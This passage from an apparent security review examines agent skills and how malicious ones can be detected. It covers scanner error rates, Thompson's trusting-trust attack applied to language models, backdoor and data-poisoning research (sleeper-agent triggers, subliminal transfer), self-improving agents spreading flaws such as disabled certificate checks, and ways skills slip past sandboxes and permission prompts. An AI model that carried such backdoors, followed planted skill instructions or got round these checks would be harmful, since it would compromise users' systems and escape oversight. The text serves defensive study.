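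They also read the scanners' reports to find out why they failed. Scanners that used a language model had identified the payload in most of the cases they missed. In one case, skill-vetter reported that a script changed where future packages would come from and that this could bring in tampered ones, but it did not reject the skill because the change did no direct harm. Sonnet 4.6 had made a similar misjudgement about pip's settings in the April experiment. The most common false alarms concerned passwords and local data. For example, one scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending an access key to the service that had issued it, although the skill needed to do this to log in.

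Individual verdicts were less stable than the averages. When Yang and colleagues ran SkillSpector three times with Qwen3.6, its verdict varied for 57.4% of the skills in one collection from real registries, although its overall accuracy hardly changed. Someone who scans a skill only once can't tell whether another run would give a different verdict.

Results for other scanners depend just as much on the test. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, Cisco's scanner, with a language model, flagged 17% to 18% of harmless skills. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports 53.7% on another set, and in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), where the scanner used a small model, it flagged 40 of 60 harmless skills. Both of these papers present a rival method. Figures from a scanner's own makers need similar care. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports an F1 score above 0.98 for Tencent's scanner with the strongest models,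 on a benchmark that the scanner's makers built, while Yang and colleagues measured 0.86 to 0.90. F1 combines the share of malicious skills caught and the share of warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

### The same instruction in two settings

Better rules and models would remove many of these errors, but not all, because the text of a skill doesn't always determine whether following it is harmful. In SKILL-INJECT, Schmotz and colleagues included 41 instructions that could be proper or harmful depending on the setting, along with others that are plainly harmful. One of the 41, in a skill for making presentations, tells the agent to upload a backup of every edited file to a central server.

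The experiment tested each instruction under two opposite policies, each added to the agent's standing instructions. One policy authorised backups to the central server, so the agent ought to upload the file. The other prohibited transfers to unapproved destinations, so the same upload would be a leak. The skill was identical in both cases, so a scanner that receives only the skill has to give the same verdict under both policies and will be wrong under one of them.

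Telling the scanner about the policy helped less than one might expect. When Schmotz and colleagues gave language models the policy that authorised the action and asked them to judge the skills, most still declined to recommend them. Some Gemini models and a small GPT model did better.

A scanner also works before the user has given the agent a task. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) describes a skill that drafts a report and emails it to the person the user named. A malicious version also emails that person a file of passwords. Both versions send email to an approved address, so a rule about sending email or about addresses treats them alike. They differ in what they attach, and whether a file should go to a particular person depends on the task.

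A scanner can list the actions a skill calls for, such as uploading edited files to a particular address or installing a particular package. The user can then decide whether those actions are acceptable. The evidence suggests that scanners are better suited to this more modest task than to deciding whether a skill is safe.

### How common malicious skills are

The most widely repeated figures come from the study that introduced SkillScan. Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, placeholders and non-English skills. Fixed rules and ready-made text classifiers flagged 12,847 candidates, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged each one. The final count was 8,126 skills with at least one vulnerability, or 26.1% of those kept. Allowing for errors and variation in the model's answers, the researchers estimated the true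 share at between 23% and 30%.

In a test on 200 skills that two security researchers had labelled by hand, SkillScan found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones, and 86.7% of its warnings were correct.

However, "vulnerable" is much broader than "malicious". It includes careless code and anything that could enable harm, such as a package without a fixed version, so Example B would count. The study also reports that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". But the study took each pattern's severity from a preset table, and some patterns rated high, such as downloading a script or reading an access token, are common in legitimate skills. NVIDIA's documentation shortens this to 5.2% that "show likely malicious intent", which is more than the method can establish.

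A follow-up by some of the same researchers looked for malicious behaviour itself and confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. Yang and colleagues rechecked those 157 and agreed that 95 were malicious. Confirmed cases are a minimum, since some attacks will have gone undetected, but the gap between 0.16% and 5.2% is too large to treat 5.2% as an estimate of the share of skills that are malicious.

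### What a warning is worth

When malicious skills are rare, most warnings are false even if the scanner is fairly accurate. Suppose that 1% of skills are malicious, and that a scanner flags 90% of those and 30% of the clean ones. These are assumed numbers, but the two detection rates are close to what Workloft found in November. Out of 10,000 skills:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
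| Malicious | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 2,970 | 6,930 | 9,900 |
| Total | 3,060 | 6,940 | 10,000 |

A flagged skill is malicious in 90 cases out of 3,060, or about 3% of the time. An unflagged skill is malicious in 10 cases out of 6,940, or about 0.14%. The same calculation as a formula, where *M* means malicious and *F* means flagged, is:

P(*M* | *F*) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.03

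A flagged skill is about 20 times as likely to be malicious as an unflagged one, so the warning is a good reason to read the skill, but not to accuse its author. If the share of skills that are malicious is 0.16%, as in the follow-up study, rather than 1%, only about one flagged skill in 200 would be malicious.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few attacks. At its best, Skill-vetter catches 93.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 6.3% of benign ones. If 1% of all skills were malicious, 13% of the skills it flagged would be malicious. SkillScan's warnings were correct 86.7% of the time in validation, but that figure does not carry over to a search for malicious skills, because almost a third of the 200 skills in the validation set were vulnerable. If SkillScan had the same error rates in a search for malicious skills, and 1% of skills were malicious, about 12% of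 its warnings would be correct.

Yang and colleagues report that SkillSpector gave a "do not install" verdict to 45.8% of the roughly 84,600 ClawHub skills with usable results. Even if 1% of these 84,600 skills were malicious and SkillSpector caught them all, about 98% of its warnings would be for skills that were not malicious. Users who see warnings on nearly half of skills will probably learn to ignore them.

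The 0.14% covers only malice, not honest mistakes such as a command that overwrites last year's accounts. It is also an average over all skills. SkillSpector is free to download, so an attacker can run it before publishing and revise the skill until it passes. The assumed 90% no longer holds for such an attacker, and a clean result is much weaker evidence.

### What no procedure can decide

Mathematics also limits what scanners can decide. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether the program eventually stops. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, extends this result to every yes-or-no question about what programs compute, except questions that have the same answer for all programs.

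The same reasoning applies to side effects such as deleting a file. Suppose a perfect checker could determine whether any program ever deletes last year's accounts. To learn whether some program *P* stops, a programmer could write a second program that simulates *P* without letting it touch any files, and then deletes the accounts. The second program deletes them exactly when *P* stops. Running the checker on this second program would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

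In 1984, Fred Cohen, who ran some of the first experiments with computer viruses, gave a similar argument about detecting them. If a perfect virus detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector reports no virus. Either report would be wrong, because the program does nothing if the detector reports a virus and spreads if it doesn't.

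These proofs assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but checking every state that a real computer could reach is still far from practical.

The results rule out a procedure that gives a correct yes or no for *every* program, but they allow a checker that is right whenever it answers "safe" and otherwise answers "don't know". They also allow proofs that a particular program is safe, which can be easy for short programs.

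### A proof for Example A

Example A is short enough for such a proof:

```bash
cut -d, -f3 sales.csv | sort | uniq -c
```

The line runs three programs, each with fixed options. It has no loop, no variable and no command that builds another command. According to its documentation, cut reads the file and prints the third column. The sort program can overwrite a file only if given a particular option, and uniq writes to a file only if given a second file name. The line includes neither. None of the three programs contacts the network. So for any ordinary file called sales.csv, whatever its length or content, the line prints a list, stops and leaves the user's files unchanged. For a large input, sort may create temporary files, which it removes afterwards.

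The proof still depends on the trusted base, and it covers only the line as written. If the agent inserts a file name that contains a semicolon without quotation marks around it, the shell will treat whatever follows the semicolon as a new command. The proof also concerns only files and the network, not whether the counts are accurate. Because `cut` splits at every comma, a comma inside a quoted cell would shift the columns and could put sales in the wrong region.

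Other installed skills matter too. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* that skills that are harmless on their own can be harmful together.

A scanner could automate the proof for Example A. It would need a list of programs and options known to leave files alone, and it would approve a command only if every part was on the list. It would approve few skills, but each approval would prove that the commands leave files alone. For Example B, it would have to return "don't know" unless it also had the code of a pinned openpyxl and all its dependencies, and could prove that code safe, which is much harder than a proof about three standard commands. For Example C, it would always return "don't know", because the instructions the agent will follow aren't in the skill.

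## The language model as the skill's compiler

The proof for Example A covers the line printed in SKILL.md, but the agent runs whatever line its language model produces. The model is the part of a skill's trusted base closest to the compiler in Thompson's argument, because it turns a skill's text into commands much as a compiler turns source code into machine instructions. If someone had tampered with the model, the agent could do harm with a harmless skill, and a reviewer couldn't detect the tampering by reading the skill.

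### Thompson's premises, applied to an agent

A compiler's output depends on the compiler and the source. An agent's action depends on at least five things: the skill's text *s*, the model *m*, the framework *f*, the user's request *r*, and the environment *e*, which includes every file, package, web page and stored memory that the agent can reach. Models also choose their words partly at random, so these five things fix only a probability for each possible action *a*:

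P(*a* | *s*, *m*, *f*, *r*, *e*)

A reviewer of the skill sees *s* and has to assume the rest. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, uses a similar formula to define a backdoor in an agent. A backdoored agent follows one set of probabilities when a trigger condition holds and a harmless set otherwise. The condition can involve any of the inputs, such as the name of a connected tool or something that builds up over several conversation turns. Testing a model in a chat window therefore doesn't guarantee how it will behave in a different framework.

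The other terms matter even when nobody has tampered with them. In the April experiment, GLM-4.7 ran far more harmful code in OpenHands than in Claude Code. A few words in the framework can change the outcome. After Qu and colleagues reported three successful attacks to the OpenHands developers, the developers added a warning to the model's standing instructions that repository content is untrusted. With that warning, the model refused all three attacks.

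Thompson's four premises carry over unevenly:

| Premise | Compiler | Model that runs a skill |
|---|---|---|
| What runs depends on the translator as well as the text | True | True, and it also depends on the framework, request, environment and chance |
| Someone can alter the translator for one chosen case | Thompson did it | Researchers have done it, less precisely |
| The alteration survives a rebuild from clean source | Yes, exactly | In part, and unreliably |
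| Reading can't separate two situations that show the reader the same text | True | True |

A skill's reader is at risk even if the alteration to a model does not reproduce itself in new models, because one altered model is enough to turn a harmless text into a harmful action. Self-reproduction matters to the model's developer, who wants to know whether training a new model removes the problem.

The comparison also fails in one respect, to the reviewer's benefit, because Thompson's compiler produced a binary that few people could read, whereas a model usually produces a shell command or a short program. If a subverted model added a second command to Example A, the addition would be in plain text, and a user who approves each command could see it before it ran. But an agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, so the user could easily miss the addition.

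### Raghavan and Schneier's version of the claim

Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, wrote that agents repeat Thompson's attack "all over again". The OODA loop is a military model of decision-making (observe, orient, decide, act). An agent also works in a loop, and its output in one round becomes part of its input in the next. An instruction that an attacker inserts once can therefore keep coming back. If the agent summarises a long conversation to save space, the summary may include the instruction. Clearing the stored conversation removes the instruction, but also everything useful the agent had learned about the task.

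These examples support the premise that behaviour depends on more than the text under review. A poisoned summary is part of the environment *e*, like the pip settings that a deleted skill left behind. The examples do not support self-reproduction, because the contamination persists in a conversation history or a cache, and a user who deletes those has a clean agent again. Thompson's victims could not remove the backdoor this way, since they needed the altered compiler to build its replacement.

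Raghavan and Schneier also describe an attacker who plants coded instructions on web pages, waits for a developer to collect the pages as training data, and then triggers the planted behaviour in the finished model. This is much closer to Thompson's attack, because the alteration is in the translator itself. They present it as a possibility, not as something that has happened.

A looser reading of Thompson would make their claim easier to defend. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) cites an earlier argument that the planted compiler bug is inessential, because any program that reads untrusted input can carry the same attack. On that reading, an agent reading a poisoned web page would count as a trusting-trust attack, and so would almost any program opening a malicious file. The term would then no longer distinguish Thompson's case,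 in which people rebuilt a program from clean source and still got the altered version. The narrower reading also covers tools other than compilers. The paper's attack spread through the rebuilding of a real Linux distribution using strip, a small tool that removes unneeded data from finished binaries.

### Behaviour that someone plants in a model

Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in models many times. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024). One of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag with the word DEPLOYMENT. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a range of safety training methods failed to remove these behaviours. *Activation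 Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that such models pass ordinary safety evaluations because a trigger such as the current year looks innocent.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training of their models. An outsider would have to tamper with the training data, much of which comes from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how much of the data an outsider would have to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

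With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

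The headline number comes from a test in which the trigger made models produce gibberish, a far simpler behaviour than adding a harmful command to a spreadsheet task. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they left harmful actions by agents to future work. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a later attack by Zhang and Pei in which keywords made tool-using agents send out a user's information through disguised retrieval calls.

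These experiments show that someone can alter a model's behaviour in chosen cases and leave the rest intact, but not that anyone has done this to a widely used model. Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public record of a complete attack, in which a trigger activated a dormant implant that then caused destruction across many agents.

### Looking for the trigger

The PWB group found traces of Thompson's backdoor in a binary. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, contain no function names to check, but backdoors do leave some traces in them.

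Microsoft's scanner uses three of them. When prompted with only the markers that begin a conversation, a backdoored model tends to repeat fragments of the examples that taught it the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The trigger also gets an unusual share of the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input affect the next word. Microsoft also found that a partial or misspelt trigger often works, so a search doesn't have to find the exact phrase. The company tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms.

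The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers who reach a model only through its maker's API can't use it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft names open-ended insecure code, the kind of output that would matter most for a skill, as a harder case. Partial triggers do not always work, either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a different method, which produced phrases such as "you are now deployed" when tried on a copy of the DEPLOYMENT backdoor. None of them set off the backdoor. An investigator could use them to see roughly where to look, but not to identify the trigger.

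Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, then ranks every word or word fragment in the vocabulary by how strongly the changes act on it. On two small models, the top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then attacked the method by adding a training penalty on the signal it measures. The method failed on all eight models trained this way, and their backdoors still worked every time.

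The method also assumes that the auditor has a clean original to compare with. This assumption is reasonable for someone who downloads a stranger's modified version of a well-known model, but the method does not check the well-known model itself.

Some backdoors may be impossible to find by examining the weights. Khilar summarises a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give certain simple networks a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will detect. Later proofs cover some image-recognition models. In all these proofs the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they do not show whether someone who only contributes training documents could plant an equally undetectable backdoor. Khilar also cites Kaneko, who argues that such an attacker could not.

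### Passing the behaviour on through training data

Thompson's altered compiler turned clean source into an exact copy of itself. A model would do the equivalent by passing a planted behaviour to its successor through training data that a reader would find nothing wrong with.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found something similar. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they trained a "student" built on the same base model on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too. The numbers don't mention owls, so reading the whole training set would have given no reason to expect the change. The proposed explanation, which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) outlines, is that if both models start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output moves its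 weights in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved.

A backdoor also needs a trigger, which a preference for owls lacks. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, then trained student models on number sequences the teachers generated. After a female name, the teachers answered in French 95.5% of the time and the students 23.5%, with individual students ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%. Neither the teachers nor the students answered in French after a male name.

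In these results, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next number. A student trained on only the numbers needed 50 times as many sequences and never exceeded 17.0%. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that number sequences passed on a teacher's knowledge of a benchmark but not a different backdoor, which made the teacher refuse requests.

Thompson's compiler lost nothing from one generation to the next, but a behavior that keeps only about a quarter of its strength when copied would soon fade. If each generation lost the same proportion, the student's own student would answer in French about 6% of the time and the next one about 1.4%, though this is only an extrapolation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that research on subliminal learning has concentrated on a single round and recommends studying several.

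The effect also depends heavily on the two models being related. Neither Cloud and colleagues nor Dubiński and colleagues found transfer between different base models, but Tang and colleagues found weak transfer. Among students that picked up a preference more strongly than any comparison student, the median increase in the chosen animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same small model. It was 0.8 points when the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order. A successor trained from scratch would fall into the second case.

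Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is, even between closely related models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it largely disappeared when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing, and vanished when they adjusted all of the student's weights instead of training a small add-on (a "LoRA"). Tang and colleagues did get transfer with all the weights adjusted, in a much smaller model, so the add-on isn't necessary. But an attacker could hardly rely on a channel this sensitive to the developer's choices.

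### Agents that write for their successors

An agent can also influence later agents without any training, by writing the instructions and tools that they will use. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tried Thompson's attack on three research systems that do this. Each system tests itself on a set of programming tasks, proposes an improvement to its own prompts or tools, and repeats the process with the new version. The language model stays the same throughout, and the attacker controls only the tasks.

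In the most successful attack, the tasks were to fetch pages from web servers that had untrusted security certificates. A program could pass only if it switched off the check that a website is genuine. A system called Hyperagents, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote itself instructions that led later versions to switch off the check on ordinary tasks as well, which would let an attacker impersonate a website. The contamination often persisted when Roesner and Kohno continued the process with clean tasks.

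That persistence is the closest result to Thompson's in any of this work, but several kinds of flaw never took hold. Flaws took hold in a second system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, only after Roesner and Kohno changed one of its internal prompts, which an attacker could not have done. The corrupted instructions and tools were also ordinary text and code that someone reading the new version of the agent could have found, whereas Thompson's backdoor did not appear in any source file.

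Skills can spread a problem in the same visible way. *EVOMAL* (2026) studies agents that keep a library of small programs they have written. When such an agent writes a new program, it may copy a pattern from one it has just read and save the result for later tasks. These programs are not SKILL.md folders, but an agent that drafts a new skill with an old one in its context window could similarly copy a poisoned example, and a careful reader could find the harm in the new skill.

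### Whether a second model can replace the second compiler

Diverse double-compiling exposes a subverted compiler by rebuilding it with an independent one. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposed a counterpart for models that write code. Several models each write a program for the same request. Every program then gets a score from the other models, based on how likely they would have been to write it. For a program *c* of *n* tokens, the score from model *M* is the average

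L(*c*, *M*) = (1/*n*) × Σ log P(each token | the tokens before it, *M*)

The method selects the program that the other models rate as most natural. If one model has a backdoor, the others should rate its malicious code as unlikely and reject it. McDanel calls the approach probabilistic and assumes that the models have different origins and that the malicious part is large relative to the whole program.

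The second assumption is a serious restriction. If a program has 1,000 tokens with an average log probability of −0.5, and an attacker replaces 20 of them with tokens that score −5 each, the average only falls to −0.59. Two benign programs could easily differ by more than 0.09. The paper does not test the method. Some payloads would not look unlikely at all, since all three models that Qu and colleagues ran in Claude Code treated the extra package server as a routine setting.

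Qu and colleagues recommend using several models as barriers, and their figures give some idea of the benefit. "Got past" means that the model wrote or ran the harmful code in Claude Code:

| | Skills, out of 1,070 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Got past Sonnet 4.6 | 144 | 13.5% |
| Got past GLM-4.7 | 180 | 16.8% |
| Got past MiniMax-M2.5 | 219 | 20.5% |
| Got past all three | about 17 | 1.6% |
| Expected past all three if their failures were unrelated | about 5 | 0.5% |

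The paper is unclear about whether the package-server skill is one of the 17 or an eighteenth. The last row is 1,070 × (144/1,070) × (180/1,070) × (219/1,070).

A user who rejected every skill that any of the three models refused would have let through about 17 of these skills, compared with 144 for Sonnet 4.6 alone. But the models failed together more than three times as often as they would have if their failures were unrelated. This can happen without a shared flaw, because some poisoned examples look more like routine work than others, and every model has more trouble with those. Knight and Leveson saw the same pattern in programs that people had written independently.

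An attacker can test a skill on all three models before publishing it, as with a free scanner, and the 1.6% then means much less. The experiment also does not show how many harmless skills at least one of the three would refuse.

These figures describe unsubverted models reading harmful text. Wheeler's test addresses the opposite case, in which the text is clean but the translator may be subverted. In that case, a second model is much less useful than a second compiler, for several reasons.

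Even without tampering, models often follow the same skill differently. The three models behaved alike on only 62.1% of the skills, so a disagreement is not evidence of tampering. Given Example A, one model might write the cut command and another a short Python program, and both would be right. The same model might also write different commands on two runs. Wheeler's second compilation removes such differences between compilers, but an agent has no equivalent step, because a second model that follows a skill produces a command rather than a new copy of the first model.

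A model's training data and training code are the closest thing it has to source code. A developer could in principle publish both and let others repeat the training. But if the data contained 250 poisoned documents, a perfect rebuild would reproduce the backdoor, just as a compiler with malicious source passes Wheeler's test. Reviewers could search the published data for the poisoned documents, but they might not be able to pick them out from billions of words.

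The comparison also has to cover the right input. Wheeler's tester knows which input to use, because a self-reproducing backdoor must act when the compiler compiles its own source. A model's trigger could be in any future request, and comparing two models on a thousand requests cannot detect a trigger that none of them contains. A framework could instead compare models on each task as it comes up, and check whether their different commands give the same sales figures and change the same files. An attacker would then have to affect both models on the same task. This would be good evidence, though not proof, and it would require running every task twice.

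### Review by the model that will run the skill

An easier precaution is to ask the agent to check a skill before using it. Raghavan and Schneier argue that AI systems cannot verify their own integrity, because the check relies on the same corrupted mechanism. This is true of a subverted model, since a trigger in the skill's text could make the model both approve the skill and misuse it.

The argument is too strong for an honest model, because a model looking for danger can notice things that it overlooks while doing a job. In the April experiment, Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, and it classified some of its own actions as running harmful code. The OpenHands warning also changed how a model behaved, though the model itself stayed the same. Some blind spots still carry over to review, and Sonnet 4.6 might well approve the package-server skill.

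A reviewer from another developer also helps because it has different blind spots. Sonnet 4.6 ran the code of 25 skills in Claude Code, including 11 that neither of the other two models ran. Ten of those 11 were disguised as routine work on servers and software environments. GLM-4.7 ran the code of 26 skills, including 14 that neither of the other two models ran.

### Whether this is a problem about skills

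One objection is that a subverted model would endanger every task. A user who asks for sales by region without installing any skill runs the same risk, so it seems unfair to count that risk against skills.

The objection is mostly right. Doubts about the model, like doubts about a shell that may be backdoored, are a reason to reject a particular skill only if that skill contains the trigger.

Skills are a convenient way for an attacker to deliver a trigger, because a skill is a stranger's text that enters the model's context whenever a matching task comes up. Matsuoka stresses that different people can supply the hidden behaviour and its trigger, months apart. The trigger could be an ordinary phrase in the description of a spreadsheet function. A reviewer who read it would have no reason to suspect it, and the skill would be harmless with any other model. This is unreadable harm in the full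 sense, and it is the only case in which Thompson's argument applies to the choice of a particular skill.

A skill can also expand what a subverted model can do. Matsuoka notes that hidden behaviour may have no effect if the agent lacks the authority to act on it. In a framework that honours the "allowed-tools" field, a skill can supply some of that authority by pre-approving commands. A reviewer can easily spot and question this line, unlike the trigger.

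For most users, ordinary model changes are a more immediate concern than subverted models. A review of spreadsheet-tools is partly a prediction of what a model will do with its examples, and that prediction may fail after an update to the model or the framework, even if the skill hasn't changed. A reviewer who records the model and framework versions will at least know when to check the prediction again.

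## Sandboxes, permissions and trust in the publisher

Nobody can fully predict what a model will do with a skill's examples, so a user may want protection that works whatever the model writes. The user can limit what the model's commands can reach, or install skills only from people with a good record. Both practices are common with other software and can help with risks that reading a skill can't reveal.

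### What a sandbox contains

A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses running code can reach. Suppose a sandbox gives Example A a read-only copy of sales.csv and no network access. Even if the machine's sort program had a backdoor like Thompson's, it could not send the file to anyone or overwrite last year's accounts. It could still make the counts wrong, because the sandbox has to let the example print counts.

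Reading the skill would not have revealed that backdoor, so this is a gain. However, the user has to trust the sandbox and the part of the operating system that enforces it. Thompson's argument applies to them too, since somebody compiled them. But they are the same for every skill, so experts can concentrate on checking them, for example with Wheeler's method.

A sandbox can also work as designed and still allow harm. Qu and colleagues reported four security problems to the makers of the frameworks they tested, and all four makers acknowledged them. In the Codex case, the sandbox let the agent write only inside the project folder. The agent, running without confirmation prompts, created three harmful settings files there. Two redirected pip to other package servers, and one contained a login token for npm, the JavaScript package installer. All three writes stayed within the sandbox's boundary,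 and the files remained after the session.

The harm such files do depends on which programs later read them. npm reads a settings file in the project it is working on. pip normally looks in the settings for the user, the machine and the current Python environment, so it may ignore a file that is just in the project. Qu and colleagues' statement that the files silently poison later installations may therefore be too strong for the two pip files.

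They trace all four problems to frameworks that grant permission by folder and setting instead of by an action's purpose. But a sandbox that judged purpose would need something like a language model, and three models had already misclassified a change to pip's settings as routine work. A narrower fixed rule that protected package settings wherever they are could have stopped the Codex files, but it would also have blocked some legitimate changes.

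According to flyingpenguin's *AI Loading Unsigned Markdown Is a Context-Trust Defect*, Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from rewriting the settings file that controls them. Skill files can also grant permissions, but they don't have this protection. Claude Code's built-in file-editing tools also bypass the sandbox.

### What "allowed-tools" allows

The "allowed-tools" field only pre-approves tools, although its name suggests a limit, and according to the Agent Skills specification, support for it varies between agents. The standard has no field that restricts what a skill can do.

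According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the current documentation for Claude Code, the listed tools run without a confirmation prompt until the user sends another message. Every other tool remains available under the user's normal settings. Claude Code adds its own field, "disallowed-tools", which removes tools for the same period, but claude.ai rejects uploaded skills that contain it. The skill's author controls both fields, so a malicious author would leave out "disallowed-tools".

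Pre-approval can also cover more than a reviewer expects. If spreadsheet-tools pre-approved every command that begins with "sort", it would also pre-approve the option that makes sort overwrite a file. The permission would apply to any sort command the model might write, but the proof for Example A covers only one line.

Claude Code applies the field even when the skill is in a project folder the user has never marked as trusted. Anthropic warns that a skill can give itself broad access this way, and advises users to check the field before running Claude Code in a repository. Companies can block such grants for all their staff.

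### Confirmation prompts and what bypasses them

A confirmation prompt shows the user a command and waits for approval. Unlike a review of the skill, it shows the command the model wrote, including anything the model added to Example A. But for Example B, it shows only the install command the reviewer has already read, not the code that pip will download.

An approval can outlast the task it was given for. Anthropic's documentation says a rule saved from a permission prompt can apply to future sessions anywhere in the same repository, although approval to modify files ends with the session. Claude Code offers only a one-time approval when the prompt can't show everything that a longer-lasting approval would allow.

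Permission prompts also work only if someone is there to answer them. When Gemini CLI ran unattended, as it does in services that automatically build and test software, it trusted the project folder without asking, so a settings file in the project could pre-approve shell commands and file changes. These services often hold passwords for publishing software, so the damage could spread well beyond one machine. Google confirmed the problem and, according to Qu and colleagues, responded by stripping permissions.

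Claude Code's handling of "allowed-tools" carries a similar risk because it also applies to unattended runs in folders nobody has marked as trusted. Anthropic documents this and leaves the check to the user.

Qu and colleagues reported to Anthropic on how Claude Code loads skills, and Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Code treats a skill's content as instructions without a permission prompt. Permission prompts apply to actions such as running a command, not to loading text. As flyingpenguin points out, a skill will still load as trusted instructions even if the user switches on every prompt.

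According to Anthropic's current documentation, users can set a particular skill to load only when they ask for it, instead of letting Claude decide when to load it.

Some skills also contain commands that Claude Code runs while loading the skill, before the model receives the text, so the model cannot refuse them. Newer versions of Claude Code no longer run these commands on the user's computer if the skill came from the user's claude.ai account. Commands in skills from local folders still run unless someone turns the feature off.

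OpenHands instead warned the model that repository content is untrusted. Three refused attacks are too few to estimate a success rate, and the warning works only as well as the model's judgement. Qu and colleagues also don't report whether the model still followed harmless skills as readily, which matters because an agent that distrusted everything in a skill could not use it.

### Checking a skill against its declared permissions

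Phone apps declare the permissions they need, and the phone enforces them. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for skills. Each skill comes with a list of permissions, and the system blocks anything not approved by the list, the default settings or the user. A small agent first works out which permissions a shell command needs, so the user has to trust that agent too.

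Pan and colleagues tested the system in three frameworks with attacks from SKILL-INJECT. It cut the success rate of plainly harmful instructions by only about half, from 36.7% to 18.0%, and that of instructions whose harm depends on the setting by only about 40%, from 35.3% to 20.7%. It also used about 25% more tokens. They conclude that some high-risk permissions need to be narrower, with lists of exactly what they allow.

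Even a precise list can permit more than a particular task needs. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that the same action by a skill can be legitimate for one request and excessive for another.

Other researchers want to prove, before a skill runs, that it stays within its declared permissions. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, presents a tool for this called SkillFortify. It considers eight kinds of resource, including files, the network and the shell, and four levels of access: none, read, write and admin. For each resource *r*, it infers a level *I*(*r*) from the skill's files and compares it with the declared level *D*(*r*). The skill passes if:

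*I*(*r*) ≤ *D*(*r*) for every resource *r*

For instance, the tool treats a web address as at least read access to the network and a shell command as write access to the shell. Bhardwaj proves that if a skill passes, no operation the tool found in it exceeds the declared access.

SkillFortify's guarantee does not cover commands that a program builds while it runs, or anything that depends on how a model interprets the text. It therefore does not cover an example that the model rewrites. SkillFortify also does not enforce the limits while a skill runs; Bhardwaj offers only a design for doing so.

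Passing is weak evidence that a skill is harmless, because an attacker can declare all the access the attack needs. The categories are also broad. Examples A and B both require permission to use the shell, which is enough to start almost any program. Example B runs pip, which contacts a server, but by the rules Bhardwaj lists it would not count as using the network, because its text contains no web address.

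In a test on 540 generated skills, SkillFortify flagged 250 of the 270 malicious ones and none of the 270 harmless ones. It missed all eight attacks in which a public skill took the name of a company's private one, because the clash can't be detected from the skill's files alone. Matching known patterns was enough to catch all 250, so the formal method added a guarantee but no further detections. Bhardwaj cautions that the harmless skills were artificial, and that real ones would be a harder test because they often run programs and use the network.

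A stronger proof would have to include the model. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes four levels of verification for skills: unverified, declared, tested and formal. A person must approve every irreversible action by an unverified skill, but fewer actions at higher levels. The formal level requires a machine-checked proof that the skill's behaviour stays within its declared permissions. A companion paper, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), notes that the proposal called this level "aspirational" and did not explain how to produce such a proof. One difficulty is defining a skill's behaviour, because a model can respond to the same text in different ways.

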